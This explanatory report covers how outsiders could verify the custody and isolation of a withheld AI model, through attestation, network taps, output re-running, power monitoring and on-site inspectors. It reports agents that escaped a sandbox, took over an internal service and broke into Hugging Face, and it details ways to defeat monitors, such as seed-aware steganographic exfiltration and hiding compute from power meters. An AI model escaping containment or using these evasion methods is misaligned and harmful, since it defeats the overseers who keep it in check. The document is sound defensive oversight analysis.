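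Attestation is more useful once somebody has discovered a flaw. The verifier can see which machines are still running the faulty version and reject them until the developer installs the fix. Without attestation, the verifier would have to rely on the developer's own list of updated machines.

### A valid report from the wrong machine

An attestation report identifies software, but it may not establish which computer the verifier is communicating with. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of a protocol that combines attestation with ordinary encrypted connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a user could check a genuine server and still send data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affected real products,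 including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

The developer of a withheld model could keep one properly configured sandbox to answer the verifier's requests and run its agents on a different machine. Fixing the connection protocol would ensure that the verifier was communicating with the sandbox described in the attestation report, but not that any agents were running there. To confirm that they were, the verifier would need to link the attested machine to the agents' work, for instance by requiring the machine's trusted execution environment to sign a record of each job and comparing those records with the model's output.

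### Physical access

TEEs protect much better against someone who controls a machine's software than against someone who can open its case. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack that used cheap electronics to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors. SC Media reported that the keys could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's GPUs. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because its TEE isn't meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel didn't plan one either.

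Another group disclosed a different physical attack in September 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small device that an attacker can install in minutes, and used it to forge attestation reports on Intel's TEE. The device costs less than $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The attacker also needs control of the server's software. The attack had a more limited effect on AMD's processors. No simple software update can remove the weakness. Intel and AMD accepted the findings but again replied that their TEEs are not meant to stop physical attacks.

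That answer gives little assurance to someone verifying a withheld model, though it may satisfy a customer who trusts the cloud provider to guard its buildings. A developer that runs its own data centre already has physical access and controls the software. If it can forge reports, the signature, random number and hash will all pass the verifier's checks, whatever the machine is running.

The developer would still need to intend the fraud and find staff willing to open a server and install a forging device. Because physical attacks must be deliberate, they weaken attestation as a defence against lies but barely affect its value for catching errors, such as a changed policy or an outdated firewall.

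Chip makers do fix flaws that attackers can use through software alone. In April 2026, ETH Zurich researchers disclosed one that let a cloud operator forge AMD's attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. They had told AMD in August 2025, and AMD released firmware updates. A verifier can now insist on the updated firmware. But a report signed by a vulnerable processor in 2025 is weaker evidence than it seemed at the time, which is a problem for anyone trying to build an unbroken record of where a model has been.

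### Trust in the chip makers

Even if a developer never touches the hardware, the verifier has to trust the company that made it. The maker issues the certificates that distinguish a genuine chip from an imitation. Attestation fails if the maker loses control of the keys it uses to issue them, or helps the developer cheat. Researchers often assume that the hardware is trustworthy. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of large AI models, makes this assumption about the H100 and excludes physical attacks.

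Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would need the chip maker's cooperation to cheat, and that users can be confident if the two have too little incentive to collude. For a withheld model, the verifier has to ask whether the chip maker and the developer have enough incentive to collude. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and, as a launch partner in Project Glasswing, had access to a withheld model itself. A suspicious foreign government would probably want more than Nvidia's certificate, even though these ties aren't evidence of collusion.

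Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on TEEs from several makers, so that people can later choose which result to believe. If a verifier required all the results to match, a cheat would have to defeat every TEE. But the weights would have to enter each TEE, and a single broken one could leak them. *TEE.fail* also worked against both Intel and AMD TEEs, so using two makers may give less protection than it appears.

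### How much attestation supports each claim

Attestation provides its strongest evidence about which code and weights a particular TEE has loaded. It can support the isolation claim by showing that earlier test results still apply. A verifier can compare hashes to confirm that the sandbox in use in August is the one that passed its tests in May. After OpenAI rebuilt its internal service in July, a verifier would have seen a new hash and known to test again.

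To let a verifier check which accounts have access, the developer can run the software that checks logins inside a TEE and include the list of approved accounts among the files that the machine hashes. The verifier would then notice any added account at the next check, but someone could still get in with a borrowed login.

Attestation is also useful when a developer offers a model with different safeguards to different customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. The server could prove that it had loaded the filters for public users. If Anthropic had attested the filter settings for its contractors' chats, the first check might have revealed the lapse, which lasted eleven months.

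The case for using hardware to verify custody of the weights is weaker. A developer can encrypt the weights and release the key only to TEEs running approved software, so that a thief who copies the encrypted file can't use it. But copies made before the encryption would still be usable. Attestation could rule out such copies only if the weights had been inside TEEs since training began, and the measurements for training on Blackwell cover just eight GPUs.

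Attestation provides no evidence that every machine running the model has been enrolled. If a thousand machines return valid reports, a thousand TEEs are running the agreed software, but there could be another machine that the developer never enrolled. Searching for the registered hash is also a poor way to find stray copies, because changing a single weight slightly gives the file a completely new hash while leaving the model's behaviour almost the same.

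## Can outsiders detect leaks or undeclared copies?

Attestation covers only the machines a developer has enrolled. To detect a leak or an undeclared copy, a verifier needs evidence from outside those machines, such as the data leaving a building, the electricity its chips draw, or how much computing they do.

The best time to catch a theft of weights is while the thief is copying them, because a copy on a disconnected drive sends no traffic and uses no electricity.

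### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up about a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can move it in a little over 13 minutes, which leaves little time to react. In June, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert a day after agents had taken over an internal service.

Limiting how much data can leave a site slows the theft of a model. At one gigabyte a day, sending out the whole model would take 1,000 days, or 500 if the thief first compresses each weight to half a byte. By then the model may be worth little. Anthropic released a public model at the level of Mythos Preview about two months after announcing the latter. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, likewise suggest that a model stolen over months or years may lose its value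 before the thief has all of it.

The limit has to apply to the whole site. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server could send out a gigabyte a day, together they could leak the full terabyte of weights in 2.4 hours.

The limit also has to leave room for legitimate use. Chat services often send an answer one token at a time, which adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). Sent this way, a gigabyte carries about five million tokens, roughly what one agent writing 58 tokens a second produces in a day. As bare text, at about four bytes per token, a gigabyte would carry 250 million. A tight limit could therefore suit a model that a few employees use, but hardly one that 200 organisations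 use. A developer that offers the model through other companies' clouds must also send them the weights, which requires an exception to the limit.

No limit of this kind stops small secrets from leaking. A 20-character password is only 20 bytes, and a command that starts an attack elsewhere may need only a few hundred. The limit would probably not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents needed an open connection more than a fast one.

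Ordinary network equipment can already count and cap the bytes leaving a building. It is harder for an outsider to confirm that the cap is in force on every route out and that nobody has carried a storage drive out.

### Recording what crosses the boundary

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Stock exchanges and telecoms companies already use taps to comply with regulations. A tap on an AI data centre has to give the verifier a record that the developer can't alter, without letting the verifier read the weights or the prompts of the developer's customers.

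Cankaya and colleagues propose a way to do both:

1. Taps on every link between the data centre and the outside world compute hashes of the traffic.
2. The taps send the verifier only the hashes, and the developer keeps the full traffic.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes and demands the data behind them.
4. The developer submits that data to a secure facility, where computers check that it matches the hashes and that the declared work explains it. The verifier learns the result but doesn't see the data.

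The developer can't secretly change its records of past traffic, because altered data would produce different hashes. If the weights were unprotected for one hour in March, the verifier could demand in June all the traffic that left during that hour. If the developer could account for every byte, that would be good evidence that no copy had left through the tapped cables.

Encrypted traffic looks like random noise, so Cankaya and colleagues would place the taps inside the building, where they would see incoming traffic after the developer's equipment decrypts it and outgoing traffic before it is encrypted. If some internal traffic is still encrypted at that point, the taps hash it anyway and the developer stores the keys for later checks. If a thief added their own encryption, the developer would have the scrambled bytes but no key and no declared job to explain them, which should prompt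 an investigation.

Someone could also hide messages in the timing of packets or in the technical fields that accompany them. The proposed device rewrites those fields and evens out the timing. It can't standardize incoming prompts in the same way, because people may word them however they like.

The verifier can detect a large theft by checking a random sample of records. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. A thief who hid a gigabyte a day in a terabyte of daily traffic would make about 0.1% of the records false, so the verifier would probably discover the theft on the first day. But if only one record in ten million contains a stolen password, 3,200 checks have only a 0.03% chance of including it.

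Taps miss anything that leaves by another route. The design assumes that guards and sensors rule out hidden radios and unauthorised cables, and it doesn't cover undeclared sites. It stops someone from getting a hidden copy's results out through the tapped cables, but it doesn't directly stop them from running the copy inside the building.

The device was still a design in June 2026. Cankaya and colleagues expected a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

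### Re-running answers to find hidden data

A thief who controls a server could also hide the weights in the model's answers. At many points in a text, several next tokens are plausible, so the thief can encode one bit by choosing between two of them. The answers would still read normally, and the company has to send them out to serve its customers.

Rinberg and colleagues use the fact that software computes a model's random choices from a starting number called a seed. If the server has to use a known seed, a trusted second server can repeat the calculation and find the token that the model should have chosen. A different token is suspicious but doesn't prove theft, because rounding differences between machines can change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied.

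In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, this method reduced the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

Turning the method into a usable alarm is harder. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested four models and found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest responses, depending on the model. They then tried an alarm that went off at the first token classed as dangerous under Rinberg and colleagues' rules. It went off in at least 98% of honest runs, each with 250 responses, and never caught a thief who didn't know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence from many responses, so this tested one simple way to use their method.

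Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built an alarm that adds up evidence across responses. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as future honest traffic resembles the traffic used to set it up. It caught every simulated thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses. But a thief who knows the seed can choose to change tokens only where two are nearly tied. On one model, a thief who did this hid 0.03 bits per token and escaped detection in all 1,000 simulated runs.

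At that rate, stealing a terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens, but stealing a 20-character password would take only about 5,300, the length of a long article. Re-running answers therefore protects the weights much better than it protects small secrets.

The same technique can be used to check whether a server is running the model the developer declared, but it can't distinguish Fable 5.2 from Mythos 5.2 unless the checker also re-runs the safeguards.

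So far, researchers have tested these detectors on open models with up to 32 billion weights. Both papers have a co-author at Anthropic. To use the method on a withheld model, a verifier would need a copy of the model's weights on a trusted server, and that extra copy would also need protection.

### Matching declared work to the chips

Taps examine work that crosses a boundary, and re-running examines work that the developer has declared. To look for undeclared work, a verifier can use compute accounting, which means estimating how much work all the known chips did, subtracting the declared work, and asking what explains the rest.

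A hidden copy of a finished model would be hard to detect from such accounts. The one-terabyte model fits in the memory of eight chips with 192 gigabytes each, which is 0.008% of a fleet of 100,000 chips. Accounting accurate to 1% could leave up to 1,000 chips unaccounted for, enough to run 125 copies.

Electricity is a natural thing to measure because every calculation uses some, but the amount varies widely by operation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that on Nvidia's A100 chip, the most energy-intensive operation they measured used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. A dishonest developer could do its declared work in a low-energy way, let the verifier assume it used a high-energy one, and use the difference for hidden work.

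Let D be the number of declared operations, and let e₁ and e₂ be the highest and lowest energy that each could plausibly use. Let S be the uncertainty about the energy the chip uses when idle, and c the energy of the cheapest hidden operation. The hidden work that could escape notice is then at most

((e₁ − e₂) × D + S) / c

If the verifier has checked the number format of the declared work, e₁ is 2.19 picojoules, e₂ is 1.10 and c is 0.51. If the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity, the first part of the formula allows hidden work equal to 0.42 × 1.09 / 0.51, or about 0.90 of the chip's capacity. The idle energy adds about 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The total can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast, so it fits in the remaining 58% of the time.

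In the worst case, a power meter could therefore miss more hidden work than the chip could do if it spent all its time on the declared kind. But the schedules that Kimpson and colleagues actually ran hid at most 41% of the chip's capacity.

The ceiling falls to 0.059 if the verifier also re-runs the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed, and assumes that the hidden work resembles one of two types Kimpson and colleagues measured. No method of checking the clock speed is ready for use. The researchers give no figure for a whole data centre, but if the same 5.9% applied to 100,000 chips, it would equal the capacity of 5,900 chips, enough to run more than 700 hidden copies.

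### Recognising work from its electrical signature

Rapid changes in a chip's electric current can also show what kind of work it is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current in five-second stretches. Their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training stood out mainly because the current dips briefly each time the chip updates the model's weights. When they disguised training by mixing small updates with inference, the detection rate fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, but an extra rule raised it to at least 98%.

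Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the reverse approach on the same type of chip, using software that learned what the declared work looked like and flagged anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for a single chip, but at the same rate per chip, a verifier monitoring 100,000 chips would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

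The method can also fail without any sign. The verifier has to record the declared work on the developer's own chips. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm's threshold. The alarm then missed one type of hidden training completely and still did not go off during declared work. To guard against this, a verifier would have to witness the recordings and regularly test the alarm with work that should trigger it.

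Neither study tested whether its detector could find a hidden copy that answers questions, which is the case that matters most for a withheld model. Such a copy is doing inference, and both detectors classify inference as legitimate when the developer has declared it. Kimpson used a single small model and didn't test whether the signature could distinguish one model's inference from another's. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses simulated data to look for hidden activity across a whole building, but it too searches for the regular rhythm of training, which inference lacks.

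### Leaving no room for a copy

A running model needs memory, which suggests a more direct test. Cankaya describes it in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. All of a machine's memory is filled with random data that can't be compressed, and the verifier then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the replies. If a hidden model occupies some of the memory, the machine has to fetch the missing pieces from somewhere else, and the delay reveals that the memory is being used.

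This test works whether or not the model is busy, so it could find a copy too small for compute accounting to detect. Filling the working memory of a whole group of machines takes tens of minutes and filling their drives takes hours, and the machines can't do their normal work in the meantime. Someone could also move the copy to another machine before its current one was tested, so the verifier would have to test every machine at once or cut the connections between groups.

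The method is at an early stage. Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a timing test over a network could distinguish one server's memory from another's.

### What the treaty designs offer

Several teams have combined these methods into larger systems. Most had in mind treaties between rival countries, where each side would want to know that the other wasn't secretly training a more powerful model. Running a copy of a withheld model takes eight chips, far fewer than the thousands it would take to break such a treaty.

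*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks. One uses security features in the AI chips, two use separate devices (network taps and physical sensors), and three rely on people. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks or restricts what the chip does. Cankaya's system uses network taps and re-runs a random sample of the work.

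| Design | Authors' view of its readiness | Use for one small withheld model |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Some chip features are already common, but cheats could probably evade the chip and device layers without much more research | Chip features and taps might show that the model is contained, but sensors probably couldn't |
| Petrie and colleagues | Some version is feasible, but early ones may be less secure | Could make the weights unusable except on approved chips |
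| Cankaya | Possible in principle with off-the-shelf parts, but still a working draft with many open problems | Could link each declared piece of work to a particular model, at monitored sites only |

Baker and colleagues limit their report to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and add that small deployments could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error. They are more hopeful about chip features and taps, because these deal with the actual code and data.

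Cankaya goes further and argues that totals, such as the computing used for training, aren't enough even for a treaty. The MIRI system would try to identify every calculation of a model's next token. That makes it more useful for a withheld model than most treaty proposals, since a verifier could ask which model produced a particular answer and on which machine. Nobody has built the whole system, but Cankaya's goals are for it to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install.

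Petrie and colleagues' proposal is the best suited to preventing undeclared copies, because it doesn't depend on finding them. The second processor would encrypt the weights before they left the chip, so that only approved chips could decrypt them. It would erase the keys if anyone tried to open the case. But as with attestation, any copies made earlier would still be usable, and today's chips don't have these cases.

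### False alarms and the choice to investigate

All these systems will sometimes raise false alarms. Cankaya points out that a hash mismatch may come from cheating, a hardware fault or a bug in the checking software. If the verifier dismisses such alarms, a cheat can pass off a violation as a malfunction, but if it treats every alarm as proof of cheating, the agreement soon collapses.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry but doesn't prove a violation. For a withheld model, the developer and the verifier would have to agree in advance on what the developer must disclose after an alarm, and how quickly. Otherwise they would have to negotiate access after the alarm, when the developer would have the most to hide.

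Imperfect checks can deter a developer from cheating. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being discovered, the chance that ten independent attempts all go undetected is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Someone who quickly steals the weights once runs that 30% risk only once, so the checks deter continued secret use better than a single theft.

### Monitoring equipment as a security risk

Equipment that can monitor everything leaving a data centre would be useful to spies. Baker and colleagues warn that taps and sensors could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They suggest using simple, public designs, scanning each device, and taking a random sample apart.

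Cankaya and colleagues would also split the optical cable that carries the hashes to the verifier, so that the developer receives the same light signal. The developer could compute the hashes independently and would notice if the tap sent anything else. Neither side would have to trust the other's processors.

Even a verifier's power sensors, which seem harmless by comparison, could help someone steal the model they are meant to protect, unless the readings stay on site. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical emissions to recover the design and weights of AI models.

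The facility that re-runs the work needs even stronger protection, because it would hold weights and customer data alongside computers that the verifier controls. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits there could matter. A machine rigged to leak data could send one bit by producing an error, so the two sides would have to agree on how many errors to tolerate.

The stored traffic creates another risk. The developer has to keep the recorded prompts and answers, or be able to reproduce them exactly, for as long as the verifier may ask about them. In Project Glasswing, those records would describe thousands of serious software flaws, some of which the partners might not have fixed yet.

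### Copies outside the declared sites

None of these devices can detect a copy at a site where they aren't installed. Someone with a stolen model could run it on their own or rented chips.

Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from the factory until they are destroyed, and checking random samples. This could expose a secret data centre with thousands of chips, but not a lone server. They cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. If eight of those were running a hidden copy, a verifier who checked 40,000 at random would have about an 8% chance of picking at least one of the eight, and would then have to work out what it was running.

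Nobody can search everywhere, so the only practical way to prove that no undeclared copy exists is to start with the machines that trained the model, since every copy of the weights comes from them. If the verifier could show that no undeclared copy had left the training sites since training began, and that none remained inside, then none could exist anywhere.

Taps, egress limits and re-running could support the first part of that proof, and memory tests could support the second. Both parts would have to cover every site that legitimately received the weights, which for Mythos Preview could include Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. The taps would have to be installed before a model is announced.

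## What could resident inspectors and insiders add?

Network taps and power meters only produce records. When a record looks odd, the developer's staff are most likely to know why. An inspector who works in their building can ask them the same day. Staff can also come forward themselves if they feel safe doing so.

### Whole-Lab Inspection

In August 2026, Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, proposed placing human inspectors inside AI companies. They call this Whole-Lab Inspection in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). Under their proposal, the United States and China would agree to slow AI development, and each would send inspectors to the other's leading companies.

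The inspectors would work on site alongside the staff. They could enter offices and data centres, examine equipment by hand and question employees. They would also have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, which is roughly what a company's head of information security can see. To get through so much material, they could use AI agents, either the company's own or trusted ones from outside, to search for possible violations.

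Choussat and Khoja think inspectors would need no new technology because AI companies already collect the evidence. They say most of these companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, and all keep logs of experiments and computing jobs. Giving inspectors access to these records might take little more than changing some permissions.

Most verification proposals try to keep the developer's secrets from the verifier, but this one mostly doesn't. Choussat and Khoja argue that inspectors would learn little that a rival state couldn't already steal, since employees move between companies, spies can bribe or coerce staff, and hackers can break into networks. This is a reason to tolerate leaks, but it doesn't prevent them. And if a foreign government can easily steal a company's models, the company's claim to have kept a withheld model in its custody is already doubtful.

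Like most treaty designs, the proposal targets large training runs, which inspectors with this much access would probably notice. To rule out secret sites, Choussat and Khoja would count chips using the manufacturers' production and sales records, but that count wouldn't reveal a withheld model running on just one server.

A reader of the LessWrong version of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* objected that inspectors would never get to see a classified site. The reply was that governments could punish a refusal, as they do when a country keeps inspectors out of a nuclear enrichment plant. But governments would first have to know that the site existed, and an intelligence agency running a withheld model on one server would give them little to notice.

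These inspectors would be more useful for checking the declared copies. They could compare new accounts with the approved list each morning, ask who changed a network rule, and look into a snapshot missing from the register.

### How often to look

Suppose an unapproved account stays open all year, and each inspection has a 30% chance of finding it. If the inspections are independent, the chance that at least one of six finds it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. So even mediocre inspectors will probably catch a lasting violation if they keep coming back. But if every team works from the same incomplete list of accounts, the chance after six inspections is still 30%.

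Short breaches are much harder to catch. In July, OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet 11 days before the alert that led the company to stop the test. Those agents left plenty of traces, but suppose a breach of the same length left none, so that an inspector could detect it only while it was happening. A one-day inspection every 91 days would have an 11/91 chance, or about 12%, of falling during the breach. If the weights were unprotected for only an hour, the chance would be about 1%.

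An inspector who is present during a breach can still miss it. If the visiting inspector has a 30% chance of noticing the 11-day breach on the day of the visit, the overall chance of detection falls to 3.6%. A resident inspector with the same 30% chance on each of the 11 days would have a 98% chance of noticing it, and even a 5% daily chance would give a 43% chance overall. The resident inspector's figures again assume that the days are independent, which is generous, because an inspector who overlooks something on Monday may well overlook it on Tuesday.

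Good logs can partly replace a resident inspector. If a breach is recorded in a log that nobody can alter, an inspector who comes two months later can still find the breach. Resident inspectors matter most for things that no log captures, such as a machine someone forgot to enrol or a drive someone carried out. Their constant presence also gives the developer no chance to tidy up before a visit.

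### Missile gates and smallpox freezers

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to continuous inspection in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty, published in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, let each side watch the gates of one plant on the other's territory for up to 13 years. American inspectors went to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city, and Soviet inspectors to Magna, Utah.

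The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles travelled in similar containers on similar railcars. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the main difference was that the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-25's second stage was 20 centimetres longer than the SS-20's.

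The plant had to declare any shipment big and heavy enough to be a banned missile. Inspectors could then weigh and measure it and image its contents with a kind of X-ray machine. Eight times a year they could also look inside a container of their choice, so the Soviets could never be sure that any given container would stay shut.

The World Health Organization (WHO) inspects the only two authorised stocks of smallpox virus, held at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* sets out a 2007 mandate to visit each site every two years.

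WHO (2018) describes a five-day visit to Atlanta in May 2017, with one day spent on the physical facilities. Two of the inspectors were allowed into the long-term storage area. The laboratory was closed for maintenance, so the team could enter areas that are hard to enter when staff are handling live virus, but they saw nobody at work. To make up for this, they chose a past transfer of samples and watched the security footage of it.

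| | Missile plant gates | Smallpox repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Continuous, for up to 13 years | Every two years in principle |
| Team | Up to 30 citizens of the other country | Independent international experts |
| Access | Gates and perimeter, but not the plant itself | Laboratory, records, staff and, for two people in 2017, the storage area |
| Who gets the results | The two governments | The public, after redaction |
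| What the inspections couldn't establish | What happened inside the plant or at other sites | How staff worked between visits, and whether anyone held undeclared stocks |

WHO hasn't always kept to its inspection schedule. Its list shows no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, and none to the CDC in Atlanta between May 2019 and May 2022. One of the CDC's long-term freezers failed between those two Atlanta visits. Staff moved the samples to another freezer in April 2021 and returned them in August, according to a CDC report quoted in *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus smallpox collection*. WHO knew about the failure because the CDC wrote to tell it.

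### What the inspectors missed

Two years before signing the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union transferred 72 SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty would ban, to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. The United States didn't learn of this until 1990, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). The Soviets argued that the transfers were legal because they came before the treaty, but the United States accused them of negotiating in bad faith.

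The Votkinsk plant had assembled SS-23 missiles, but even perfect monitoring of its gate from 1988 would have missed them because they had already left. Similarly, inspectors who arrive at an AI developer after someone has copied the weights will be too late to see it happen.

Russia later built a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation* estimates that covert development began by the mid-2000s, a few years after the right to watch the gates expired. Inspectors at Votkinsk would probably have missed it anyway, because they were there to look for ballistic missiles.

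Russia tested the 9M729 missile at long range from a fixed launcher and at short range from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long-range tests from fixed launchers for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. An inspector who saw only one kind of test might have found nothing wrong. Similarly, changes to a sandbox that each look harmless can together breach it.

Inspecting declared smallpox stocks can't show that no others exist. In 2014, US government scientists found forgotten vials of the virus in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus near Washington. The claim that only two sites held the virus had been false for decades, even though nobody had been hiding the vials.

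### Weights are easier to copy

The INF inspectors could ignore anything too small or too light to be a missile stage. Each week, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history, and inspectors needed only a measuring tape to clear the larger loads. No such cut-off exists for model weights, so inspectors at the gate of a data centre would have to search every bag and phone, and would still miss anything sent over a cable.

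Smallpox is a closer comparison, because a thief could take a trace of virus from a vial, grow more elsewhere, and leave the inventory looking correct. But growing the virus safely takes a specialised laboratory and rare skills, while copying a file takes ordinary equipment. Copying also leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector who examines the file the next day will find no sign of the copying unless a log recorded that somebody read it.

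Inspectors of a withheld model would therefore be more useful inside the building than at its gate. They could see who has permission to open the weights and who asks for exceptions to the rules, which would help most in checking the claims about access and isolation. To check custody and completeness, they would still need the technical monitoring described earlier, because nobody can watch every file being copied.

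### Asking the staff

The INF Treaty's inspection protocol, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required inspectors to put their questions through an escort. Whole-Lab Inspection would let inspectors question employees directly. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, also treats access to personnel as a component of verification.

Direct questions are a good way to uncover honest mistakes. The OpenAI team that saw agents on the internet in May had no obvious reason to hide it. An inspector who regularly asked teams what had surprised them might have learned about the agents' messages weeks before the company's leaders did.

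Interviews can also expose a lie if enough people know the truth. Suppose 20 employees know about an undeclared copy, and each independently has a 10% chance of revealing it in a private interview. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With three employees, it is only 27%, and someone who steals the weights alone has no colleagues who could reveal it.

A whistleblower can volunteer information that an inspector may not think to ask about. The missing SS-23s came to light this way when East Germany's reformist government disclosed them after the hard-line government fell. American satellites spotted some of the missiles only after that disclosure. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that they might otherwise have stayed hidden indefinitely.

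Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in California, where the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and from using contracts to silence them. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

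The act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An employee who knew a company was lying about a dangerous model's isolation would therefore have a good case for protection, but one who reported an honest mistake, such as an unregistered snapshot, might not.

The act also covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. That excludes contractors and may exclude many engineers, yet the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview reportedly involved a contractor's worker. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, but running a leaky sandbox may not be illegal. Neither law is designed for people who go to journalists.

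European rules are broader in some ways. The European Union's AI Act applies the EU whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. The directive also covers contractors and, in limited circumstances, people who go public.

A resident inspector would give worried staff someone on site to tell. In California, though, their legal protection for doing so might depend on who sent the inspector. A federal inspector would probably count as a federal authority, but one from a rival company or a foreign government would not.

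### Spying, dependence and skill

The INF negotiators assumed that inspectors might be spies. Under the protocol, each side could reject people on the other's list of inspectors, examine the equipment that inspectors brought, and escort them everywhere. An AI developer could adopt similar rules and let inspectors read records only on terminals that can't save or send anything.

The INF Treaty gave inspectors' papers and living quarters diplomatic protection, so their hosts couldn't search them. This was safe at Votkinsk because a missile is too large to hide among papers or in living quarters. Copying the rule at an AI company would be dangerous because an inspector could hide a drive containing the whole model among the protected papers.

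Inspectors also depend on their hosts. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse at Votkinsk from 1991, recalled in a letter published by the Federation of American Scientists that 30 people lived on about 2.5 acres. They had to ask permission 24 hours before leaving, and the Soviets often refused.

The dependence affected the inspections too. American inspectors couldn't use their imaging machine until the Soviets agreed it was ready, in March 1990, 20 months after inspections began. That month a railcar carrying a missile sat in the American compound for eight days while officials argued about scanning it. The Soviets then let the inspectors look inside, removed the railcar, and sent out two more that the Americans hadn't scanned. The US secretary of state protested, and a team of experts from both countries settled the dispute.

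A dispute like that would be harder to contain at an AI developer, because model weights could leave the site within minutes, while the missile stayed under American watch during most of the argument. The inspectors would also depend on the company for logs, search tools, and perhaps the AI agents that read the logs.

Long stays can make inspectors friendly with the people they are checking. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports lasting friendships and even marriages. There is no sign that these relationships weakened the inspections, and American team leaders at Votkinsk usually changed every month or two, which would have limited the risk. AI companies' systems are complicated enough that inspectors who left after a month or two might have only just learned how they work.

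It's also unclear whether inspectors would spot a fault that the company's own experts had missed. The inspectors at Votkinsk could tell the missiles apart by measuring them, but there is no such simple measurement for a sandbox. OpenAI's responders misjudged the alert in June even though they knew the system.

METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring showed that skilled outsiders can help, but few people can do this work, and AI developers also want to hire them.

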